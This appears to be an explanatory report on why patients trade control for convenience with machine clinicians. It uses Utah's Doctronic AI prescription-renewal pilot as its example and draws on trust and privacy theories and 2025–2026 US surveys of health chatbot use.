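# Patients' trust in machine clinicians: when people give up control for convenience

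## What patients hand over to a machine clinician, and what they get

A machine clinician is software or a robot that does a task a doctor or nurse would do for a patient, such as taking a history, diagnosing, prescribing or examining. Millions of people now use one, mostly as a chatbot on a phone. Whether they should trust it depends partly on how good it is. But patients also weigh what they get from it, such as an answer the same night or a saved journey, against what they give up. Psychologists, economists and medical researchers have been trying to work out how patients make that trade-off.

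A prescription renewal is a small example of the exchange. Suppose a woman in rural Utah has taken the same blood-pressure tablet for two years and has no refills left and no regular doctor. To get more, she would have to book a visit as a new patient, and the wait can last weeks or months, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The Office is a state agency that can relax a rule for one company for a limited time to learn how an AI product works in practice. In January 2026, the state announced an alternative for patients like her, a chatbot from the startup Doctronic.

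The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the steps for renewing a prescription. The patient opens a free account, proves her identity and sends a photograph of the pill bottle. Software matches the name on the label to hers and looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national source of pharmacy records. She then answers a chatbot's questions about what the medicine is for, whether it works and any side effects, as well as her allergies, other medicines and changes in her health. If her answers raise no concerns, the order goes to the pharmacy of her choice, for up to 90 days. The Office thought this could cut the wait from weeks to minutes.

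### Three kinds of control

Control means a patient's say over three things: the medical decision, the use of personal data, and whether a human is involved.

Doctronic's software can only renew what a clinician has already prescribed. A physician has to make any change of dose, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. So the patient loses a chance to ask for a lower dose, or whether she still needs the tablet at all. She may be losing less than she thinks, because her doctor might have approved the renewal without a careful review. Doctronic argued in its proposal to the state that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, and the Office described covering doctors who work through a queue of refill requests after only a limited look at recent tests.

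Doctronic may need more data from a patient than a busy clinic would. She supplies an identity document, usually a selfie, a photograph of the medicine bottle, her pharmacy history and everything she types. Under the draft agreement, Doctronic must tell her beforehand exactly how it will use and share these data, and may not sell them or use them for advertising, even with her name removed. These terms are strict, but the state negotiated them, and the patient can only accept the disclosure or leave the page.

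Patients in these pilots can ask for a person at any point without giving a reason, so in a sense they keep human contact. But they have to ask for it, whereas in a clinic they would have met someone by default.

People may care about one kind of control and hardly at all about another. Someone might be glad to skip the conversation but appalled by the selfie. Patients can also trade one kind of control for another. In May 2026 the Office recommended that Doctronic encourage each patient, early on, either to let it fetch her full medical record or to take a free remote appointment with a clinician, while allowing her to decline both. A patient who accepts one of these options is choosing whether to give up more data or talk to a human.

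### What counts as convenience

Convenience covers savings in time, money, travel, effort or embarrassment. In the Utah case, the obvious saving is time. *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (Medical Economics, 2026) reported that Doctronic charged $4 per renewal at launch. Doctronic's proposal to the state priced an ordinary video visit with one of its doctors at $39. Travel matters because, by Doctronic's account, all but five Utah counties are short of primary care physicians in at least some areas. Savings in effort are harder to establish. The Utah Office of AI Policy mentioned round-the-clock service and support in several languages on its page for the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, but it had only anecdotal evidence.

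The least visible benefit is avoiding embarrassment. The medicines on Doctronic's list include birth control and antidepressants, and some people would presumably rather type about these than discuss them in person. Doctronic's free health chat is anonymous by default, but a renewal cannot be, because the company has to make sure that the tablets go to the right person. Patients who renew this way therefore leave a record with their name on it.

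Convenience can itself protect patients' health. Doctronic pointed out that a person who runs out of blood-pressure pills and waits three weeks for an appointment may skip doses, which raises the risk of stroke or heart attack. The company has an interest in making this argument, but the medical point is correct.

### The machines, and who checks them

The term "machine clinician" covers devices with little in common. For a patient, the most important difference between them is who, if anyone, looks at the output before it affects her.

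| Machine | What it does for a patient | Who checks the output |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Claude | Answers health questions along with every other kind | Usually nobody except the patient |
| Symptom checker | Runs through questions about symptoms, then lists possible causes and how soon to seek care | Nobody case by case, though clinicians may have helped to write or test the questions |
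| Autonomous diagnostic device | Reads an image or signal and gives a result for one disease or a few | Nobody re-reads the image first; a clinician takes over after a worrying result |
| Prescribing system | Renews a prescription or, more rarely, starts one | At first a physician, order by order; later perhaps only a sample, afterwards |
| Virtual nurse on a screen | Explains instructions, gives reminders and asks after symptoms, often through an animated figure | Staff typically set the content and receive alerts; nobody approves each reply |
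| Physical robot | Assists in surgery, takes a sample, or carries a camera for a distant doctor | Anyone from a surgeon who steers every movement to a staff member standing by |

A general chatbot only produces text, and the patient alone checks it and acts on it. Diagnostic devices have a narrower task and more authority within it. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the sale of the first device that gives a screening result without a clinician also interpreting the image. It checks people with diabetes for eye disease. Prescribing systems go further, because their output can give a patient access to a drug. Most of those in Utah may only renew prescriptions, but one from Nolla Health may also diagnose mild acne in adults and prescribe creams for it.

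Software has had a part in prescribing for decades, but a smaller one. The older tools described in *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (2025), a review of thirty years of research, applied fixed rules, such as flagging two drugs that clash, and often needed a human to settle anything complicated. Staff used them for advice, and patients never dealt with them.

An autonomous AI system's medical output takes effect without a clinician first approving that case. With a human in the loop, a clinician reviews the output, or can overrule it, before it takes effect. Public descriptions do not always make this distinction. In January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) presented the Doctronic pilot as a test of "autonomous AI", and Medical Economics opened its report with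 approvals "without a physician signing off". But in the pilot's first phase, a physician had to approve every order before it reached a pharmacy, as the magazine explained later in its report. The system had a human in the loop and would become autonomous only in a later phase, so patients who read only the headlines would have wrongly believed that no physician was checking the orders.

These distinctions are a little less clear in practice. Every renewal in these pilots carries a licensed physician's name, even if no physician has seen it, because physicians set the protocol that the software follows. The name identifies who is accountable but does not show that anyone reviewed the renewal. Reviewing a sample of cases later may protect future patients, but it does not put a human in the loop, because the current patient has already taken the tablets. However, pharmacists can refer a renewal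 to a physician before dispensing it, so a human may still question an order from an autonomous system.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is the willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects it to act well on one's behalf. The woman in Utah trusts the chatbot if she lets it decide whether her tablet still suits her, expecting it to catch a problem she could not spot herself. The definition comes from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which is about people at work and adds that the willingness holds whether or not one can monitor or control the other party. On this account, a readiness to give up control is a large part of trust itself, not just a result of it.

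Reliance is acting on a machine's output, whether or not one trusts it. A patient relies on a chatbot when she takes the tablets it recommends. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a study of AI assistants, likewise treats reliance as observable behaviour and trust as a belief. Lee and See gave a practical reason for this distinction in *Trust in automation* (2004), a review on which much later work builds. If researchers define trust as behaviour, they will mistake other influences on behaviour, such as workload or self-confidence, for trust.

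Some philosophers think the word "trust" does not apply to machine clinicians. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* sets out the argument that we trust only those who can betray us, such as a colleague who has made a commitment. An algorithm makes no commitment, so we merely rely on it, as we rely on a bridge. Mayer and colleagues also had in mind a trusted party that seems to act of its own will. One reply is to accept a weaker definition, in which trusting a medical algorithm means relying on it while monitoring less closely whatever makes it reliable. That seems good enough for most purposes. A patient may also be trusting the people behind the machine (the company, the physician whose name is on the order, the state), who can certainly break a commitment.

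Calibrated trust matches how well the machine performs. Over-trust exceeds that performance, and under-trust falls short of it. In the Utah case, the software works from a pharmacy's dispensing record. A full medical record may also hold kidney tests, which matter for some blood-pressure drugs, and readings that show the patient's blood pressure has fallen too low. A patient who takes the renewal as a sign that someone has checked her kidneys is over-trusting. The state limited the harm this mistake can do by excluding drugs that need routine laboratory tests. A patient who expects the software to flag a clash between two medicines on her record, but sees someone who can measure her blood pressure about her dizzy spells, has her trust about right, provided the software is good at spotting clashes. A patient who ignores a correct warning about a clash because it came from a computer is under-trusting.

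It matters which functions patients trust a machine clinician to perform, as well as how much they trust it. Lee and See called this specificity. If someone trusts "the app" equally to renew an existing prescription and to judge a new chest pain, a single trust score would not reveal the problem.

Whether trust is well calibrated depends on somebody's judgment of how much trust a machine deserves. Piehl, Janssen and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature on trust in medical AI among health professionals in *Between map and maze*, and objected that discussions of over-trust and under-trust tend to leave this judgment unaddressed. Patients are probably worse placed than professionals to make it, since they seldom see how a system performs across many cases.

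Appropriate reliance is a stricter standard that applies to each piece of advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) takes up a definition of it as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. A patient who follows everything a nearly faultless system recommends will do well, but by this standard she is merely complying. The standard is demanding because, to recognise the one bad renewal, she would need the knowledge that people go to a clinician for.

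A patient can also rely on a chatbot without trusting it at all, for example when her bottle is empty and the next appointment is three weeks away. Mayer and colleagues noted that people cooperate without trust when they lack alternatives, or when some outside control constrains the other party. The second condition matters when a human oversees the machine, because a patient may go along only because a doctor will check the order, without trusting the software. A patient may also trust the chatbot to handle her renewal and still not use it, because her medicine is not on the list, she is seeing her doctor on Thursday anyway, or the identity check is more trouble than a phone call.

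### What the evidence can measure

Researchers study patients' views of machine clinicians in three main ways, and each measures something different. Surveys record stated attitudes, but an answer has no consequences for the respondent, and two people who tick the same box may be picturing different machines. Experiments with hypothetical choices describe a situation, vary details such as who makes the diagnosis and how long the wait is, and ask people what they would do. This makes participants choose between competing benefits, but they aren't ill and don't have to live with their choices. Records of real behaviour show what patients did when their choices had consequences. However, these records measure reliance, which depends on price, habit and the lack of anything better as well as trust, and the people who chose to use a service may differ from those who stayed away.

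What people say in a survey, choose in an experiment and do in practice can differ even when they answer honestly. Lee and See borrowed a model from social psychology in which beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour, with circumstances intervening along the way. The woman in Utah might tell a survey that she would not trust a chatbot with her medicines. In an experiment, she might choose the doctor if the wait is two days and the chatbot if it is three weeks. Then, late one evening with two tablets left, she might renew by chatbot without much thought. Researchers also often use one measure to stand for another. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that studies have used how often people follow a machine's advice as a sign of both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance. Two studies that report on "trust" may therefore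 have measured different things.

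## Theories of why people trust machines and give up control

Researchers who study patients and machine clinicians mostly borrow their theories from other fields. The main theories of trust were first developed for office workers and for people who operate autopilots and factory controls. Theories of when people take a computer's advice come from forecasting experiments, and theories of privacy come from research on online shopping and from philosophy. Each explains part of why patients give up control for convenience.

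### Why people trust each other

Mayer and colleagues proposed that people's trust in another party depends on how they judge its ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain. Benevolence is the wish to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that this person finds acceptable, which people infer from a record of fair dealing and from whether words match deeds. A party can rate high on one quality and low on another. For example, a brilliant surgeon may care little about her patients. People also vary in how readily they trust others in general, and this matters most when they know little about the other party.

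The theory predicts that trust in a machine doctor will vary from task to task, because ability is specific to a domain. A company that earns money from each prescription should also find it hard to seem benevolent, however good its software. Mayer and colleagues expected integrity to matter most at the start of a relationship, when people can ask around about someone's honesty but have not yet seen how that person treats them. They expected benevolence to matter more as the relationship goes on. If so, new users of a machine clinician should rely on its reputation and on official approval, and a family doctor of fifteen years should have an advantage that would be hard for a chatbot consulted twice a year to match.

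In this theory, a person compares her trust with the risk she sees in the situation and goes ahead if the trust is greater. The outcome then changes her view of the other party. If a renewal goes wrong, the patient may conclude that the software is not very good, or that the company knew about the fault and kept quiet. The second conclusion would presumably damage her trust for longer.

The theory covers only parties who seem to act of their own will. In Mayer and colleagues' example, a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. The theory therefore applies to a prescribing chatbot only if the chatbot is more like a colleague than like the weather. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Development of the perceived AI–physician consistency and trust scale for cardiology*, treat it as enough like a colleague for the theory to apply. Their questionnaire, for heart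 patients who consult a chatbot before they see a doctor, covers the chatbot's competence and benevolence but has no separate heading for integrity. It also includes questions about trust in the physician for comparison. Ten experts have rated the questions, but the team has not yet tested them on patients.

### Why people trust automation

Lee and See started from accidents and missed opportunities. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that might have helped them. To explain both kinds of failure, Lee and See took the grounds on which people trust each other and adapted them to machines.

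| Between people | In automation | What a patient might ask about a prescribing chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance: what the system does, and how reliably | How often does it miss a clash between two drugs? |
| Integrity | Process: how the system works, and whether its method suits the situation | What does it check before it renews a tablet? |
| Benevolence | Purpose: why its designers built it, and whether people use it as they intended | Did the company build it to help patients or to sell more prescriptions? |

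Purpose is the hardest basis of trust to carry over from people to machines, because a machine has no intentions of its own. Lee and See argue that a machine embodies its designers' intentions, so people can judge it by what they learn about those intentions.

Trust between people often begins with reliable behaviour and only later becomes faith, but trust in automation can begin with faith. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, operators who had read what a system was for had high trust in its purpose from the start. When a hospital or a state announces a machine doctor, patients may likewise start with more trust than its record justifies. Such trust may not last, because trust with a single basis tends to be fragile. A patient who trusts the software only because it is officially approved may abandon it after one bad prescription renewal, while someone who also knows how it checks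 for drug interactions might put the error in proportion.

Besides calibration, Lee and See wanted trust to have good resolution, meaning that it closely tracks differences in capability. Suppose one symptom checker is right 60% of the time and another 95%. If a patient trusts them about equally, her trust has poor resolution, even if it is well calibrated for one of them.

The theory also suggests that patients will trust a machine more if they understand how it works. Gong, Tang and Peng (2024), in *The effect of subjective understanding on patients’ trust in AI pharmacy intravenous*, studied this with robots that mix drugs for intravenous drips. They asked 200 patients at a hospital in western China to choose between a pharmacist and a robot. They told the patients that both were free, that they would not meet either one, and that the two performed about equally well. All but 13 patients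 chose the pharmacist.

In a follow-up experiment, 130 people recruited online imagined needing a drip. Those assigned to the robot trusted it less than the others trusted the pharmacist, and felt they understood it less. But both groups knew little about the procedures, and got only about one of three factual questions right. People seem to have trusted the pharmacist partly because they felt, without much reason, that they understood what pharmacists do. Explanations may therefore fail to bring trust into line with performance, since an explanation that makes people feel well informed may raise their trust whether or not the machine deserves it.

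### The case against trusting machines

*Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) argues that patients can rely on a machine but not trust it. It begins with a burglar who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday. He relies on her to do so again, but it would be odd to say that he trusts her. A man who has seen the same doctor for fifteen years about a painful illness both relies on her and trusts her.

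Hatherley takes two explanations of the difference from earlier philosophers. The first is that trust involves a belief about motives: I think that you bear me goodwill, or that you take my interests into account because they are mine. The second is that trust involves a belief about what you ought to do, so my trust places you under an obligation and I can blame you if you let me down. Medical AI fits neither explanation, because it has no motives and nobody would sensibly blame it for a fatal misdiagnosis. People would hold the designers, the hospital or the supervising clinician responsible instead. Hatherley argues that saying one trusts medical AI is like saying one trusts the sun to rise.

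Hatherley thinks that if machines come to outperform doctors, doctors will have a duty to defer to them, and patients will lose out by depending on something they cannot trust. Trusting patients are more willing to seek care, reveal sensitive information and stick to a treatment. But patients would lose these benefits only if the benefits come from trust in the full sense and mere reliance would not produce them. A patient may well take her tablets on the advice of software that she regards only as a good calculator.

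Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, replied that a machine can be trustworthy on at least one philosophical account, which requires only that people believe it will do what it is supposed to do. Mainz accepts that this may reduce trust to reliability, but questions why that would matter when patients mostly want accurate and consistent results. On this view, it makes little sense to complain that an algorithm is not trustworthy.

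Mainz also denies that trust creates obligations. In his example, a Jehovah's Witness refuses a transfusion from his daughter that would save his life, and trusts his doctor not to tell his wife about the option. Mainz finds it implausible that this trust, by itself, gives the doctor a moral duty to stay silent. This is a fair objection to one of Hatherley's premises, but it doesn't affect the point about blame, because software can't answer for a mistake the way a doctor can.

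The sports-car reply works well for a device that reads a retinal image, but less well for a chatbot that writes as if it cared, because the patient may believe that the chatbot has goodwill. Lee and See had already warned that people attribute motives to automation as it takes on human traits such as speech.

Other writers develop the idea that patients trust the people behind the machine. *Intentional machines* defends trust in medical AI by arguing that technical means make human intentions present in it, which is similar to what Lee and See said about designers. Tumminelli, Caltagirone and colleagues (2025) argue that trustworthiness belongs to a network in which humans still play a fundamental role, rather than to the machine alone. Hatherley's argument does not rule this out, because he explicitly sets aside trust in groups and institutions.

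Klincewicz points out in *Institutional Trust in Medicine in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that few people work out the odds before letting a doctor they don't know examine them. They trust the medical profession, and that trust carries over to its members. It also softens bad news, because a patient who believes her doctor cared can accept that nothing could be done. When an algorithm makes the decision, Klincewicz expects patients to turn their anger on the platform, on medicine as an institution, and on any doctor who adopted the software without enough thought. Repeated software errors could therefore reduce the trust that patients now give doctors by default.

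*Trust, Risk, and Uncertainty Surrounding the Use of AI in Health Care* (Godinho Nascimento, Abdulkarim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 papers on public attitudes published between 2022 and 2024, and found that trust extended beyond algorithms to care providers, developers and governing institutions. So a person who says she trusts medical AI may be thinking of her hospital.

Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues (2021), in *Before and beyond trust*, object to moving trust to institutions. They argue that asking the public to trust technology companies means asking people to accept that the companies are free to betray them. They would rather have the law secure people's reliance on companies, so that a company behaves well because it faces a penalty if it does not. Under Utah's ban on selling patients' data, for example, a patient does not need to believe that Doctronic wishes her well,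 as long as she believes that the state would enforce the ban.

Philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to trust a machine, but patients can feel such trust even if Hatherley is right that they are confused.

### Watching a machine make mistakes

*Algorithm aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) showed that people often do not choose the adviser with the better record. Participants forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, and could earn money for accuracy. Some first watched a statistical model make forecasts and saw that it was sometimes wrong. Participants then chose whether to tie their pay to the model's forecasts or to a human's, which in some versions were their own. Watching the model made people less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. They seemed to lose confidence in the model faster than in a person who made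 the same mistake.

In a second paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same researchers let some participants adjust the model's forecasts. These participants were considerably more likely to use the model than people who could not change its forecasts. A tight limit on changes worked about as well as a loose one, so people apparently wanted some control but did not much mind how little they had.

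That finding suggests that a patient who can pick between two equivalent creams, or ask for a person at any stage, may accept a machine clinician she would otherwise refuse. But a company could also offer a token choice to win acceptance while keeping control of every decision that matters. The experiments involved forecasts, however, and adjusting a forecast does not carry the risk of physical harm that a patient takes when she adjusts her own dose.

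In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. Participants made an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their answer. Everyone got the same advice, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The preference for the algorithm weakened when participants chose between its estimate and their own, and experienced forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did.

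The two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm fail, and they kept the final say. The participants who shunned the model in 2015 had seen its errors and could only use its forecasts unchanged. If these differences explain the results, a patient should be fairly open to a chatbot's suggestion and much warier of a system whose output takes effect without her approval, especially after she has seen it make a mistake. Consistent with this, Godinho Nascimento and colleagues report higher trust in AI that supports health professionals than in AI that replaces them.

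None of these forecasting tasks concerned the participant's own body. Patients may also be averse to machines because of uniqueness neglect, the worry that a machine will treat them as an average case.

Responsibility may matter as well. In an experiment that Lee and See describe, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some believed they could give it to an automatic controller and others to another operator, but both groups had the same automatic controller. Trust was more closely related to the decision to delegate when people thought they were dealing with a machine, possibly because they felt they shared responsibility with a human partner but kept all of it when they used the controller. Similarly, a patient who takes a chatbot's advice may feel that any mistake will be her own fault, whereas a doctor would share the blame.

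### Privacy as a price and privacy as a rule

Giving up data needs a separate explanation, because a patient may think a system gives excellent medical care and still not want it to have her records. According to the privacy calculus, people disclose information when the benefit they expect exceeds the risk they perceive. Dinev and Hart (2006), in *An Extended Privacy Calculus Model for E-Commerce Transactions*, applied the idea to internet users and found that trust and personal interest could together outweigh worries about privacy. The theory predicts that patients will hand over more data when the reward is bigger, such as a free consultation, or when a company makes the risk look smaller.

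Research on medical AI often follows the same logic of benefits and risks. *Patients' Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health Care* (Esmaeilzadeh, Mirzaei and Dharanikota, 2021) asked 634 people in the United States to consider care from a doctor, a doctor with AI, or AI alone, for either a short-lived or a chronic illness. Participants only imagined these scenarios and did not have to share any data. Privacy concerns, perceived benefits and intention to use the service differed between the scenarios, but worry about errors did not differ significantly. People evidently distinguish between these risks, so a single "risk" score would hide the difference.

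The obvious weakness of the privacy calculus is that patients can rarely work out the risk. A woman who photographs her pill bottle cannot know who will have the picture in five years, or what someone might infer from it.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offered the main rival theory, contextual integrity, and developed it at length in *Privacy in Context* (2010). She argues that every social setting has norms about who sends information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it passes. A flow of information is acceptable if it fits these norms. A new flow that breaks them needs a justification, for example that it serves the purposes of medicine better than the old practice did. So a patient may tell her doctor about an antidepressant and expect the pharmacist to know, yet object strongly if an advertiser or her employer finds out. The information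 is equally sensitive in each case, but the recipient and the terms differ.

The English scheme care.data illustrates the difference. It was launched in 2013 to make family doctors' records available for research and other purposes. Kerasidou and colleagues report that people objected to the growing role of commerce in healthcare and doubted that the new commercial partners were committed to the public good. The scheme was eventually withdrawn. A believer in the privacy calculus would say that its organisers failed to explain the benefits. On Nissenbaum's theory, the problem was that patients had given the information to a doctor for their own care and it was now going somewhere else, which better publicity would not have changed. Kerasidou and colleagues also doubt that publicity could have saved the scheme, because it would not have addressed people's reasons for distrust.

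The theories also differ over consent. Under the privacy calculus, a patient who has read a clear notice and clicked "agree" has accepted the exchange of her data for the service, but under contextual integrity, the flow of her data may still be wrong, particularly if her only alternative was to go without her medication.

### When a patient hands over

A simple threshold brings most of these ideas together. A patient hands over to the machine when:

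**machine's benefit + convenience − privacy cost > doctor's benefit**

Both benefits are the patient's own estimates, so they already reflect how much she trusts each party. Convenience is what she saves by not going to the doctor. Privacy loss is the information she gives up beyond what the doctor would have asked for.

In an example with invented numbers, the woman in Utah who needs more blood-pressure tablets values a renewal by a doctor at 70 points and one by the chatbot at 50, because she trusts the doctor more. The selfie and the other extra data subtract 10 points. Each day of waiting avoided adds 2.

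| Wait for the doctor | Value of the chatbot | Value of the doctor | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 50 + 4 − 10 = 44 | 70 | Doctor |
| 15 days | 50 + 30 − 10 = 70 | 70 | Either |
| 21 days | 50 + 42 − 10 = 82 | 70 | Chatbot |

Her trust in the chatbot and her trust in the doctor both stay the same from row to row, and only the wait changes. She doesn't trust the chatbot more than the doctor, though someone who saw only the last row might think so.

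The other theories imply different numbers. If she catches the chatbot in an error, its benefit might fall to 40, and she would then wait up to 20 days for the doctor before switching to the chatbot. Giving her a little control over the result might bring the benefit back to 50. Given Hatherley's concern, the doctor's benefit should also include the value of being looked after by someone who can be held to account.

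Contextual integrity is harder to reconcile with weighing benefits against risks, because under this theory some data flows are unacceptable whatever the benefit. If the chatbot reported the patient's medicines to her employer, she might refuse to use it however long the wait. Weighing benefits against risks makes sense only for flows that she already regards as legitimate.

It also leaves out a third option, which is to do nothing. Faced with a three-week wait and a chatbot she dislikes, she may simply stop taking the tablets. Few patients add up points. Lee and See thought that trust depends less on calculation than on feelings and rough categories, such as "this is on the hospital's website, so it must be all right". The threshold is therefore best read as showing the direction of each consideration's effect. To measure the size of that effect, researchers have to observe people's choices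 as the wait, the price and the provider vary separately.

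## What patients say in surveys about trust, convenience and control

In 2025 and 2026, US pollsters asked patients many times what they thought of machine clinicians, mostly chatbots. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults between 24 February and 2 March 2026. Of these, 32% said they had used an AI tool or chatbot in the past year for information or advice about their physical or mental health, while 80% had asked a health professional and 68% had used a search engine.

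### Why the headline figures differ

Other polls put the share of users between 22% and 62%. Two of the figures come from Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, in *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026) and *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026). The polling company Gallup supplied another for *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), by West Health, a group of nonprofits concerned with the cost of care. The highest figure is from a Harris Poll for the medical reference publisher Merck Manuals, reported in *Survey Shows More Than 3 in 5 Americans Use AI Tools* (2026).

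| Source | Date of survey | Adults | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues (Pew) | October 2025 | 5,111 | Getting health information from AI chatbots at least sometimes | 22% |
| West Health (Gallup) | October to December 2025 | 5,660 | Having used an AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice | 25% |
| KFF | February to March 2026 | 1,343 | Having done so in the past year | 32% |
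| Kikuchi and colleagues (Pew) | June 2026 | 3,488 | Ever using chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons | 34% |
| Merck Manuals (Harris) | Published April 2026 | 2,057 | Having used AI tools, including Siri and Google Assistant, for medical information | 62% |

Most of the spread comes from how the questions were asked. In October 2025, 7% of Pew's respondents said they got health information from chatbots often, 15% sometimes, 18% rarely and 59% never. Pew's headline figure of 22% leaves out those who answered "rarely". Including them makes it 40%, which is more than the 34% Pew found eight months later, but use probably did not fall. Pew Research Center (2026) shows that the June interview first asked whether people "ever use" a chatbot, and only the 51% who said yes got the health questions. Someone who once asked ChatGPT about a rash might answer "rarely" to the October question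 and "no" to the first June question.

The time period also affects the comparison. Gallup's follow-up questions covered only the past 30 days, and PBS reported the 25% figure as use within that period. KFF's figure covers a year, so one would expect it to be higher.

The definition of AI probably matters most. Siri and Google Assistant were on many people's phones long before ChatGPT, which helps to explain the 62%. Gallup also counted the AI summaries that appear with web search results. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report that 55% of recent users had consulted these summaries, compared with 61% who had consulted general chatbots. KFF points out that people who use a search engine may read such summaries without having looked for them, and polls cannot count people who do not notice they are using AI. About a third of US adults seems a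 fair estimate of how many deliberately use a chatbot over a year or so.

Pew draws its respondents from a standing panel that it recruits by post, and even this careful sample has limits. Kikuchi and colleagues report that 86% of the panel members they approached in June took part, but the rate falls to 3% once it includes everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it. Pew weights the answers to match the adult population, but weighting cannot correct for every difference. For example, people willing to fill in online questionnaires may also be more willing to type their symptoms into a chatbot.

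### Why people ask a chatbot

Speed ranked first or tied for first in all three polls that covered users' reasons. In KFF's poll, 65% of users said wanting quick information or support was a major reason. Far fewer (19%) said they could not afford to see a doctor, and 18% said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. In Gallup's poll, 42% of users said they wanted help outside normal business hours, 27% did not want to pay for a visit, and 14% were unable to pay.

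Some people, though, use a chatbot because they have no alternative, so their use is weak evidence that they trust it. In KFF's survey, 38% of users under 30 said a major reason was that they had no provider or could not get an appointment, compared with 6% of users aged 50 and over. Raynes and Maese report that 32% of recent users with household incomes below $24,000 had turned to AI because they could not pay for a visit, compared with 2% of those with incomes of $180,000 or more.

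Yet Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 48% of upper-income adults used chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults. Lack of access therefore explains some of this use, but not most of it.

Avoiding embarrassment is the hardest benefit to measure, because the answers depend so much on the question's wording. Among Gallup's recent users, 18% said they had been too embarrassed to talk to a person. In KFF's poll, 36% said a major reason was that they felt more comfortable looking up health topics privately. About half of Pew's chatbot health users said they used chatbots to get information they were uncomfortable talking about. The same people could easily produce all three figures, since fewer will admit to being embarrassed than to preferring privacy.

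KFF reported that 42% of people who asked a chatbot about physical health did not follow up with a professional, nor did 58% of those who asked about mental health. Many of them may not have needed to, because the most common use was to look up symptoms or general information.

Gallup's question was a better test of whether chatbots replace doctors. Gallup asked recent users whether information or advice from AI had led them to miss a visit they would otherwise have made, and 14% said yes. West Health projects this to roughly 14 million adults, but 14% of the 66 million users it reports is about 9 million. Respondents also had to guess what they would have done without the chatbot, and a survey cannot show whether the missed visits did any harm.

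### More convenient than accurate

In October 2025, Pew asked people to rate each source of health information they used. The table gives the percentage who chose "extremely" or "very" for each quality, as reported by Pasquini and colleagues.

| Source | Convenient | Easy to understand | Personalised | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care providers | 49 | 55 | 52 | 65 |
| Major health websites | 59 | 42 | 10 | 48 |
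| AI chatbots | 48 | 41 | 23 | 18 |
| Social media | 40 | 30 | 11 | 7 |

Chatbot users were more than twice as likely to call the information highly convenient as highly accurate. Similarly, only 18% of the AI users KFF surveyed said a major reason for using AI was that it seemed as reliable as a provider. Many people evidently consult a source they regard as second best, as one would expect if convenience can make up for lower trust.

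The gap depends partly on whether "somewhat accurate" counts as a favorable rating. A majority of chatbot users chose that middle answer, and 23% said the information was not too or not at all accurate. Pew asked for one rating to cover different uses, but "somewhat accurate" may be good enough for someone who wants to know what a word in a lab report means and not for someone deciding whether to ignore a chest pain.

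More surprisingly, chatbots scored no better than doctors for convenience. But people rated only the sources they used, and some patients can see a doctor much more easily than others, so the two groups of raters differ. Among people who got information from providers, 51% of the insured said it was highly convenient to get, compared with 31% of the uninsured, so a chatbot saves some people far more trouble than others.

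Polls differ on how many users trust what chatbots tell them. KFF found that 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to provide reliable health information. Among recent users in Gallup's poll, only 33% trusted the information, and 4% strongly trusted its accuracy. But Gallup let people answer that they neither trusted nor distrusted it, and a third did. Many of those people might have chosen "a fair amount" in KFF's poll.

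None of these figures shows whether people's trust matches the accuracy of the answers they get. Researchers would need to measure that accuracy separately, because half of the adults in Pew's October survey said it was at least somewhat difficult to tell whether health information is accurate.

### Worried about privacy, and uploading anyway

In KFF's poll, 77% of adults said they were very or somewhat concerned about the privacy of medical information that people give to AI tools. Yet 41% of adults who had used AI for health, or 13% of all adults, had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or a doctor's notes. Of those who had uploaded such information, 65% said they were also concerned about privacy.

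This looks like the privacy paradox, for which researchers have several competing explanations. But the worry may be fairly mild, since only a quarter of the uploaders were "very concerned". Under the privacy calculus, mild worry is compatible with uploading. KFF did not ask what people thought might happen to their data, or what they would give up to prevent it. The uploaders seem a little less worried than the public overall, but KFF interviewed fewer than 200 of them, so chance may account for part of the difference.

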